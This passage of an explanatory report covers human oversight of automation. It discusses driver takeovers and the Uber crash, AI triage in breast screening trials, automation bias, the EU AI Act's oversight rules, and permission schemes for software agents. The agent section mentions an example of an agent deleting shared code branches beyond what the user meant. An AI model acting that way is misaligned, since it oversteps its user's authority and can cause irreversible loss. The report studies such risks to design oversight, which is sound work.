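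The first input is also only the start of the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that earlier studies recommended with the takeover times measured in them. The average takeover took 2.65 seconds, and the recommended margin on top of that was 6 seconds. A budget can also be too long, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time from the traffic and from sensors in the cabin, then add a margin. They call this promising but say it needs further study. A wrong prediction would do the most harm to slow drivers, whom the method is meant to protect.

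In a meta-analysis of 51 studies by Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis, summarised by the Athens road safety observatory NRSO, shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and less steady lane-keeping. A carmaker that tests only takeover time could approve an alarm that startles drivers into swerving.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected data on 16,446 takeovers from level 2 automation on ordinary roads, by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. They excluded planned manoeuvres such as turns and lane changes and analysed the remaining 6,206 takeovers. When drivers braked or steered, they had begun before the automation disengaged 65.6% of the time, which means many drivers notice trouble without being prompted.

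Taking over did not immediately make the situation safe. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed. Of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged, 78.5% had a shorter minimum time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Emergency braking that switches off as soon as a driver touches the controls would therefore leave drivers unprotected when they are closest to a collision.

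The data contain only takeovers that happened, so they can't show how often drivers missed a hazard. The drivers had also installed recording equipment or volunteered to use it, and may pay more attention than most.

### Designs that ask less of the driver

Designers can remove the fallback driver by restricting where and when the car operates. A level 4 robotaxi may drive only in a mapped part of a city, below a certain speed and in suitable weather, and must reach a safe state by itself if something goes wrong. The software in Uber's test car would engage only on a mapped route, but the operator had to judge whether the weather was within limits. A car without an operator must detect heavy rain itself.

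Even without a driver, people exercise prior control by choosing the area and conditions in which the car operates. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, which is a person's ability to override a machine, from indirect control, which is justified trust in the machine's performance. They found that US transport guidance from 2018 no longer assumed a human driver, while some states still required safety drivers. Removing the driver makes sense only if there is strong evidence that the machine can make up for the loss of an attentive driver.

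If a car still has a driver, cameras can check whether that person is watching the road. After the Tempe crash, Uber added such a system and a second operator. The system alerts an operator who has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The exact delay matters because the Tempe operator's last downward glance began 6 seconds before impact. An alert after 3 seconds would have left her 3 seconds to react, while an alert after 5 seconds would have left her only 1. A 3-second limit would also have triggered about seven alerts in the last three minutes before the crash, which might have ended the test drive before Herzberg stepped into the road. But a camera can only measure where drivers are looking, so it can miss one who is staring at the road while thinking about something else.

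Uber also changed the automation. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, had the software keep an object's past positions when the object's classification changed, and phased out the braking pause. Because these changes protect a pedestrian even when the operator is distracted, they are better safeguards than another instruction to the operator to pay attention.

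Remote assistance gives a person more time to respond than a driver has. If roadworks block a robotaxi's lane, the car can stop while someone in a control room decides whether it may go around. The car still does the driving and checks that the way is clear. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* notes that SAE J3016 treats an assistant, a driver and a fallback-ready user as separate roles, which one person cannot hold at the same time. This separation is useful because an assistant helping several cars cannot also be expected to brake for one of them. A remote assistant is a reasonable fallback only for problems that can wait while the car is stopped.

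### The UN rules of 2026

A UN forum on vehicle standards adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. One is a global technical regulation that countries write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets participating countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The rules cover fully autonomous vehicles but not driver assistance, according to CTV News. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that they also cover vehicles without driver controls.

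Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the car-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that under the rules some automated functions need a fallback user and others must work without one. A system that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before handing over, and must bring the car to a safe and controlled state if the user doesn't respond. Both kinds of system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within their operating conditions. The designer therefore has to plan for a user who doesn't respond, which Uber's design in 2018 did not do adequately.

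The rules are less specific about how much proof is enough. According to the session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This suits automated driving, where a sufficient time budget depends on speed, traffic and the driver. Approval authorities therefore need the expertise to challenge a manufacturer's assumptions about its users, as a reviewer would challenge an optimistic C1 rating.

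The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that the fallback user's role must be clear. A British proposal for guidance on the rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, considers an awkward situation in which a police officer tells a car to pull over or avoid a road. The car could hand over control if it has a fallback user. Otherwise, it might need remote intervention, or the officer might have to drive it. The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments to both sets of rules.

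## Breast screening: testing which scans need a second human reader

Researchers can test a human role more directly in breast screening than in driving. A screening programme can randomly assign women to one of two arrangements of radiologists and software, then count the cancers each arrangement finds and misses.

### Two readers for every scan

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* cites a meta-analysis that found two readers detect about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one. In Germany the two readers work independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader can see the first one's assessment.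 Radiologists discuss difficult scans at a consensus meeting before deciding whether to recall the woman for further tests.

Double reading takes a lot of work for each cancer found. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that fewer than 1% of British scans show signs of cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Two readers also miss signs of cancer. When researchers look back at the last scans of women whose cancers appeared between screenings, they find highly suspicious signs in 20% to 30% of those scans.

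Software that scores each mammogram for risk lets a screening programme assign two human readers to some scans, one to others and none to the rest, even though the function, reading a mammogram, is always the same. Lång and colleagues list further options, such as sending every high-risk scan to a consensus meeting or recalling the riskiest cases automatically.

### How the Swedish trial divided the scans

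The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It enrolled women aged 40 to 80 at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After each woman's scan, the hospital's image archive assigned her at random to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.

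| Risk score | Human readers | What the readers saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% of scans | Two | The same, with a flag and an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

Readers knew the software's score from the start but had to examine the image before switching on its marks. Radiologists made every recall decision and often disagreed with the software, recalling only 39% of the women with flagged scans. The 0.7% of scans that the software failed to score went to ordinary double reading. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

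At least one person read every scan, and the software determined only whether a second person would read it too. The researchers still worried that single readers would miss cancers, so they planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if the detection rate in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000, compared with the usual rate of about 5.

### What the trial found

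Lång and colleagues published the safety check in 2023. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covered all 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the main outcome.

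| Publication | Measure | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 2023 | Readings | 46,345 | 83,231 |
| 2025 | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 2025 | Women recalled who had no cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 2025 | Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| 2026 | Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| 2026 | Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

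In the full trial, radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings. They recalled only seven more women who turned out not to have cancer.

Those figures alone could not show that the arrangement was safe, because a detection rate counts only the cancers that readers find. If the software gives a dangerous tumour a low score and the single reader misses it too, the tumour appears in no statistic until the woman develops a symptom. Cancers that emerge between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, are called interval cancers, and they generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening. A programme could therefore report a better detection rate while doing more harm if it found many more slow-growing tumours but missed a few more aggressive ones.

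The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with statistical uncertainty ranging from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its limit but did not prove a reduction. Setting the limit meant judging how much harm was acceptable in return for saving radiologists' time. At the standard group's rate, 20% more would mean about 35 extra interval cancers for every 100,000 women. The trial did not measure deaths.

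The safety check also recorded how many cancers radiologists found at each score. The last column below uses Lång and colleagues' assumption that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour.

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans per cancer | Reading time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 | About 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 | About 33 minutes, with two readers |

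A second reader's time is better spent on scans with a score of 10 than on the rest. The flagged scans alone, 1.2% of the total, contained more than half of the cancers found.

### When the software is wrong

A single reader adds protection only if they are willing to disagree with the software. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and graded them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast scans, after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen these grades themselves. The first ten were correct, which encouraged trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

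| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A designer therefore cannot count a person who sees the AI's answer first as an independent second reader. The experiment probably does not predict the error rate in a clinic, because it used a simulated system that was wrong in 30% of the test cases and no patient's health depended on the answers. A more accurate system might not help, because radiologists, like drivers, may grow less watchful as failures become rarer.

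Experience may protect readers from AI errors better in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI.

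One remedy is to hide the software's opinion until the radiologist has recorded one. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that went further by treating the AI as an additional reader whose results the radiologists could not see. Any scan above a set risk score went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Dratsch also told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that readers who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias.

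MASAI's designers instead tried to use the bias. They expected that readers who knew a scan was low-risk would raise fewer false alarms, and that those who knew it was high-risk would overlook less. The steady rate of false positives suggests that readers did not simply follow high scores. It is weak evidence about low scores, where too much trust would lead to missed cancers. The interval cancer results are more reassuring on that point, though they do not rule out a small increase.

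### Objections to the Swedish evidence

MASAI used one make of scanner and one AI system, and radiologists at a single unit in Malmö read all the scans. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues accept that the results may not apply where readers are less experienced. The Dratsch experiment supports that concern, because inexperienced readers corrected the fewest wrong suggestions.

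Evidence from other countries partly answers this objection. The Capital Region of Denmark has used AI to choose between single and double reading in routine screening since November 2021, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites studies other than MASAI in which detection was 17% and 18% higher with AI. Those studies did not assign women at random, so differences between the women or the clinics could explain part of the gain.

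Another objection concerns overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the standard group. Hernström and colleagues reply that none of the increase came from the lowest grade, the kind most likely to stay harmless, and that about half came from the highest. The AI group also had 53 more invasive cancers, most of them small.

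Their reply is only partly convincing. The largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer in the interval that followed. Without AI, most of the other 65 would have been found at a later screening or never, and the trial cannot yet show how many belong to each group. The next screening rounds should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI mainly brings diagnosis forward, but not if it mainly adds overdiagnosis.

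Critics also worry that radiologists who work with AI will lose skill. Lång and colleagues themselves warn that good results could lead to over-reliance and more harmful automation bias over time. The AI group's advantage in detection grew from 20% at the safety check to 29% in the full trial, possibly because of practice and growing trust, according to Hernström and colleagues. More trust may have helped readers act on correct warnings, but it could make them less likely to question a low score.

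MASAI provides little evidence about how AI affects radiologists' skill over the long term, because its radiologists kept practising without AI. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so they spent about half their sessions on ordinary double reading. A programme that switched entirely to AI-supported reading would lose that practice. It could keep some by scheduling regular sessions without AI, which would also show whether radiologists were getting worse at reading unaided.

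### Letting AI clear scans alone

Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 low-risk scans, so those scans may not need a human reader. If the software had cleared them alone, the AI group would have needed about 15,900 readings, about 81% fewer than standard practice instead of 44% fewer. Radiologists would still have found 238 cancers, or 6.0 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group.

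Supporters can therefore argue that letting software clear scans alone would be better than today's double reading and would free radiologists for patients who need them. Opponents can compare it with the arrangement in MASAI, which found cancer at screening in six more women. Both comparisons are fair, and the choice between them depends partly on whether the programme has enough radiologists to read the low-risk scans.

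Researchers first tried the idea on old scans. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish simulation in which scans with low AI scores went into a "no radiologist" stream. The results suggested that AI could halve the human workload. In another simulation, described in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the software cleared normal scans and recalled suspicious ones, leaving radiologists only those in between. This cut the workload by 62.6% and false positives by 25.1%.

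A Spanish team then ran a prospective study of 31,301 women in which software alone classed low-risk scans as normal, and two radiologists read each of the other scans with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the study used the same version of Transpara as MASAI.

| | MASAI | Spanish study |
|---|---|---|
| Readers for low-risk scans | One | None |
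| Change in reading workload | −44.2% | −63.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 to 6.4 | 6.3 to 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 1.9% to 2.1% | 4.8% to 5.5% |
| Interval cancers | Within the preset limit | Not in the reported results |

The Spanish arrangement saved more reading but recalled seven more women per 1,000 to find one more cancer. In MASAI, the AI group had about 1.5 more recalls and 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000. The comparison is rough because the countries had different starting points. The missing interval cancer rate matters more, because it is most likely to reveal cancers that the software wrongly cleared.

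When the software clears a scan, people have only prior control, through their choice of the threshold and the women it applies to. They would need an exception for women who report symptoms, because software that judges only the image would miss that information. In MASAI, 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores from 1 to 9 followed symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. Spot checks afterwards would be a weak safeguard, because a radiologist who reread 5% of the low-risk scans, or about 1,500, would usually find no cancer at MASAI's rate. A programme would learn more by tracing every later diagnosis through the cancer registry.

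Regulators appear not to have accepted this use. *When the Robot Says "You're Fine" and Is Actually Right* (2026), an anonymous blog post from March, says that no system is approved for fully autonomous screening decisions and that all approved products are labelled as assistants. The post is weak evidence about the whole market, but it fits the researchers' caution. Lång and colleagues say that the law and ethics of using AI as a standalone reader are uncertain, and that leaving the final decision to a radiologist is a practical way to meet existing legal requirements. The Spanish team called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

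Britain's EDITH trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will cover nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will read every scan, Zhang reports, and the health service will change its procedure only if AI-assisted reading proves as safe and effective as current practice. Even then, the plan is to go from two human readers to one for some scans. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

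## The European Union's AI Act: oversight required by type of use

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, identifies high-risk systems by their intended use. They include software that analyses mammograms, ranks job applicants or picks a face out of a crowd. The Act will require the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it leaves each maker to decide which functions need human involvement.

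### How the Act selects systems

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under EU safety law and needs an outside conformity check, as many medical devices do. Or its purpose may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

Much depends on the purpose that the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) declares. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July changes, software meant only for convenience or better performance has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. For example, a program that shortens the wait for a lift is not a safety component unless a fault in it could open the doors between floors.

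A provider can also exempt a listed system by documenting that it poses no significant risk, unless the system profiles individuals, as a program that ranks applicants does.

The nuclear procedure and the Pentagon's safety standard assess each function by the consequences of its failure. The Act classifies systems by use, which is quicker because a regulator can classify a recruitment program without knowing how it works. It also covers discrimination, which a scale of injuries and financial losses would miss. But the classification is crude, because a recruitment program that reads CVs, ranks applicants, sends refusals and books interview rooms counts as a single high-risk system. The Act also requires no oversight of software that is neither on the list nor part of a regulated product, however dangerous one of its functions may be.

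### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which gives designers a reason to treat its functions differently. The right-hand column below applies the article's five abilities to a ranking program.

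| Overseers must be able to | With a program that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that its makers never tested it on career changers, and notice when scores suddenly fall |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Recognise when they are accepting the ranking without reading the applications |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know that a score of 80 compares the applicant with past recruits and is not an 80% chance of success |
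| Disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it | Move an applicant up the list, or fill a post without the program |
| Intervene or stop it safely | Halt a batch before the program sends any refusals |

The provider must *enable* overseers to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Like the UN group's revised wording on understanding weapons, this requirement does not guarantee that anyone will understand the system.

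Providers can build oversight measures into the product, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to carry out, such as staffing and working hours. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An instruction to "allow three minutes" per applicant would be stronger than "allow sufficient time", because an inspector could check it, whereas an employer could claim that ten seconds was sufficient.

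An overseer's authority is harder to inspect. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on a compliance website, argues that overseers lack authority if a manager reviews every override as an exception.

### The two-person check

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The Act requires this because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person identified, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

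The word "separately" matters because a second check catches more errors when it doesn't depend on the first. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each checker, working alone, would wrongly confirm 10 of them. If their mistakes are independent, about one false match will get past both. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and simply accepts it half the time, five or six will. Even checkers who work apart may make the same mistake if both rely on the same blurred photograph.

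The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so a police force that relies on the exception needs some other check on its matches.

### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. Article 14 would therefore not apply to targeting software such as Maven, even in a European army. According to the Act's recitals (its explanatory introduction), national security is the member states' own responsibility, and international law is the better framework for lethal force. States in the UN talks have not agreed on what international law requires of designers.

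The exclusion depends on the word "exclusively". Suppose a company makes software that searches recorded video for faces:

- If it sells the software only to armies, for military use, the Act does not apply.
- If it also markets the software to airports, the product has to comply, although the army's own use remains excluded.
- If an army lends its copy to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, that use falls under the Act, and the police must make sure the system complies.

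A company that wants to sell to both civilian and military buyers can save effort by building one product to the civilian standard. The Act would not prohibit it from selling armies a separate version without the override or the logs.

### Dates and unfinished standards

No provider is legally required to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week before that date the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. The listed uses include employment systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

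The July regulation also limits who will have to comply with Article 14. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. A ranking program that first reaches companies in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 14. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements, which could include those on oversight. Machinery has joined cars among the products to which Article 14 does not apply directly. The rules for those products must include equivalent requirements.

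The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards matter because the article contains no numbers. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the corresponding requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects for which standards are still being prepared.

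A draft standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August 2026, and the German comment period ended on 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft's page at the German standards institute, DIN. The draft covers terms, concepts, requirements and guidance and is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to specify how long a recruiter needs. CEN-CENELEC adopted a companion standard on quality management on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

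The European standards bodies have also introduced a faster procedure, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If the first consultation on a draft is positive, they skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next edition. A standard adopted this way could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

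### From the article to particular functions

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, includes a template that can help designers apply Article 14 to individual functions. Designers first describe the task and its risks, the AI system and its known failures, the people who use it, and the organisation's rules. They then describe up to three layers of oversight. Real-time overseers correct single outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns over days or weeks and can have the system retrained, and compliance overseers enforce legal duties. For each layer, designers record what the overseers monitor, how they assess risk, how they decide, and what they can do about a problem.

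One of the framework's test cases is a program that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound and unfamiliar accents cause errors in the transcript, which can lower an applicant's score. The hiring manager gets a warning about likely transcription errors and can ignore the score. A technician monitors fairness measures across groups, and a compliance officer can stop the scoring. The case includes no threshold for how many errors should trigger any of these steps, so an employer would have to set one.

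The same approach works for a program that ranks written applications. Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications, and the program shows the 100 it ranks highest to a recruiter, who invites 40 people to interview.

| Function | What could go wrong | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Extract facts from CVs | It misreads an unusual layout or a foreign qualification | The recruiter sees the CV beside the extracted facts; a technician tracks errors by layout and language |
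| Score and rank | It repeats prejudices from past hiring | A compliance officer compares groups and can suspend scoring |
| Select the top 100 | Good applicants below the line disappear from view | The recruiter reads 50 random applications from the other 900, without seeing their scores |
| Send refusals | An error becomes final before anyone notices it | Nothing goes out until the recruiter releases the batch |
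| Book interviews | Two appointments clash | Applicants can change the time |

The third row covers the oversight that a designer is most likely to forget. A recruiter who studies the top 100 carefully still checks only the applicants the program selected. At three minutes each, reading all 1,000 applications would take 50 hours, while reading the random sample takes two and a half. If the program has wrongly rejected 18 of the 900, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would not identify the other 17, but it would give the recruiter a reason to hold back the refusals and call the technician.

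A recruiter who reads every application may still miss discrimination. If the program shortlists 70 of 500 applicants with local degrees and 30 of 500 with foreign ones, each decision can look reasonable on its own. The difference between 14% and 6% appears only in the totals, and someone must then find out whether the job's requirements justify it.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

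The template shows who oversees what, but the people in it may still be unable to do their jobs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk:

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference. A recruiter who can move applicants up the list does not have it if the refusals have already gone out.
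- **Epistemic access** is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risk. A prejudiced recruiter with full powers could use them to make the ranking less fair.

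The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An employer therefore cannot fairly blame a recruiter for a biased shortlist if the recruiter had no way to notice the bias.

Article 14 mainly provides for epistemic access and causal power. Its clause on automation bias touches on self-control, but none of the five abilities it lists concerns what the overseer wants, which depends largely on how the employer organises the work. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the remedy for unfairness is to invite applicants who look weaker on paper. The hiring manager in Gaube and colleagues' case has a similar double role and must also finish quickly. An employer could avoid the conflict by giving the random sample to someone whose performance review does not depend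 on how fast the company fills its posts.

People who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention, but if only overrides require a written report, accepting the ranking becomes the easy option. The program could instead require reasons in a random selection of cases, whether or not the recruiter changed the ranking.

### Oversight as a job

Recruiters who become overseers check an AI system's work instead of doing the work they trained for. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied this change in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science. The participants checked an AI system's grading of student tests, a task they had previously done themselves. Each group met twice, for two hours each time. In the first session, participants had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, less than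 15 seconds per answer. In the second, they designed a better screen on paper.

Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrated on borderline grades, or picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two strategies also make sense for reducing risk. The third may keep people motivated, but they end up checking answers that the AI probably grades well too.

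The participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI reached its grades, contribute meaningfully to the result, and have contact with other overseers. The researchers combined these wishes with a psychological model of good work to produce twelve design considerations. For the ranking program, they suggest sending recruiters the applicants near the cut-off, such as those ranked 80 to 120, in addition to the random sample. The researchers aimed to learn what overseers need rather than to measure how well overseers perform, and a workshop of twelve people cannot show that such a design catches more errors.

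### Can people do what the law assigns them?

The American researcher Ben Green doubts that people can provide the oversight that such rules require. In a 2022 paper on government algorithms, Green examined 41 policy documents and compared the oversight they call for with research on how people use automated advice. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote the conclusion that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions". People accept wrong outputs and also override correct ones. Green argues that oversight rules therefore fail to help and also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Instead of relying on individual overseers, Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an organisation must produce evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before it relies on them to do so.

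Later work supports parts of this criticism. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on the AI Act, calls human oversight a necessary safeguard but finds that the Act relies on doubtful assumptions about human judgement and knowledge. Giving overseers explanations to help them interpret an output may not be enough. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Julia Cecil and others in which explanations did not reduce the harm from wrong AI advice in a personnel selection task.

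Sterz and colleagues find the evidence more mixed, and cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors. They also describe a method in which the machine produces a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, which has improved accuracy on certain tasks. The method needs past cases with known right answers, so it would suit checking whether a CV shows a driving licence better than deciding who deserves an interview.

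A more direct reply to Green is that providers and deployers can test oversight before they rely on it. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide to Article 14 from the Spanish AI agency AESIA, recommends a "forced error" mode that tests users with planted errors. In the ranking program, testers could swap the extracted facts of 40 applicants and count how many swaps the recruiters catch. If they catch 30, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 86%, so a trial this small can reveal very poor oversight but cannot prove that oversight is excellent. Repeating the trial every few months would show whether recruiters become less careful with practice.

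This reply incorporates much of Green's argument, since Green also wants evidence first. The reply works best for errors with a clear right answer. Testers can easily plant a misread diploma, but honest recruiters may disagree about whether a particular ranking is unfair. The Act sets no minimum catch rate, although very poor results would be strong evidence that the system fails Article 14's requirement that people be able to oversee it effectively.

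The provider of a ranking program will judge those results itself because, among the listed uses, the Act provides for outside assessment bodies only for biometric systems. An employer that wants independent evidence will have to run the forced-error trial with its own recruiters, preferably before signing the contract.

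## Software agents: choosing which actions need a person's approval

A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task by operating other programs. It can read files and web pages, write and delete files, run code, send messages and make payments. The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do, whereas an employer can do this for a ranking program before buying it.

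Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that no one can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Agents can also find new tools while they work, and one short command can start a program that does almost anything the computer permits.

Designers sort an agent's actions into types and decide whether the agent can take each type freely, must report it after acting, or must wait for approval. Requiring approval puts the user in the loop for that action, while a report only lets the user correct it afterwards.

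### How to sort actions

Designers usually start by asking whether someone can undo an action. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early agent for using websites, sorted actions by how severe the possible harm was and how easily it could be reversed. Searching for shoes needed no safeguard, but buying them did, because the agent might order the wrong pair. The amount of money involved also matters, because the agent might make a mistake in spending it.

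Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, adds two criteria. The first is reach, meaning whether an action affects only the user's own files or also other people, money or the physical world. The second is the sensitivity of the data. Reading a bank record changes nothing but exposes financial information, so a rule that lets agents read everything would be too permissive.

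The last criterion is uncertainty about what the user wants. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent tries to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer.

Sorting by type also produces errors. Yan had a language model label 100 unfamiliar tools from their descriptions. It matched human labellers on the main action for 90% of the tools, but on every action for only 69%. The labels describe what a tool can do, so a deletion tool gets the same label whether it is about to delete a scratch file or the company's accounts.

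### An office task

Suppose an office manager tells an agent: "Arrange a training day in March for 20 staff, for under £2,000, and clear out last year's files." The criteria might lead to this division:

| Action | Deciding factor | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read the team calendar and last year's plan | Changes nothing | Runs freely |
| Compare venues online | Changes nothing and shares no private data | Runs freely |
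| Write an agenda in a new file | Easy to delete | Runs freely |
| Move last year's files to an archive folder | Easy to undo, but colleagues may look for them | Reported |
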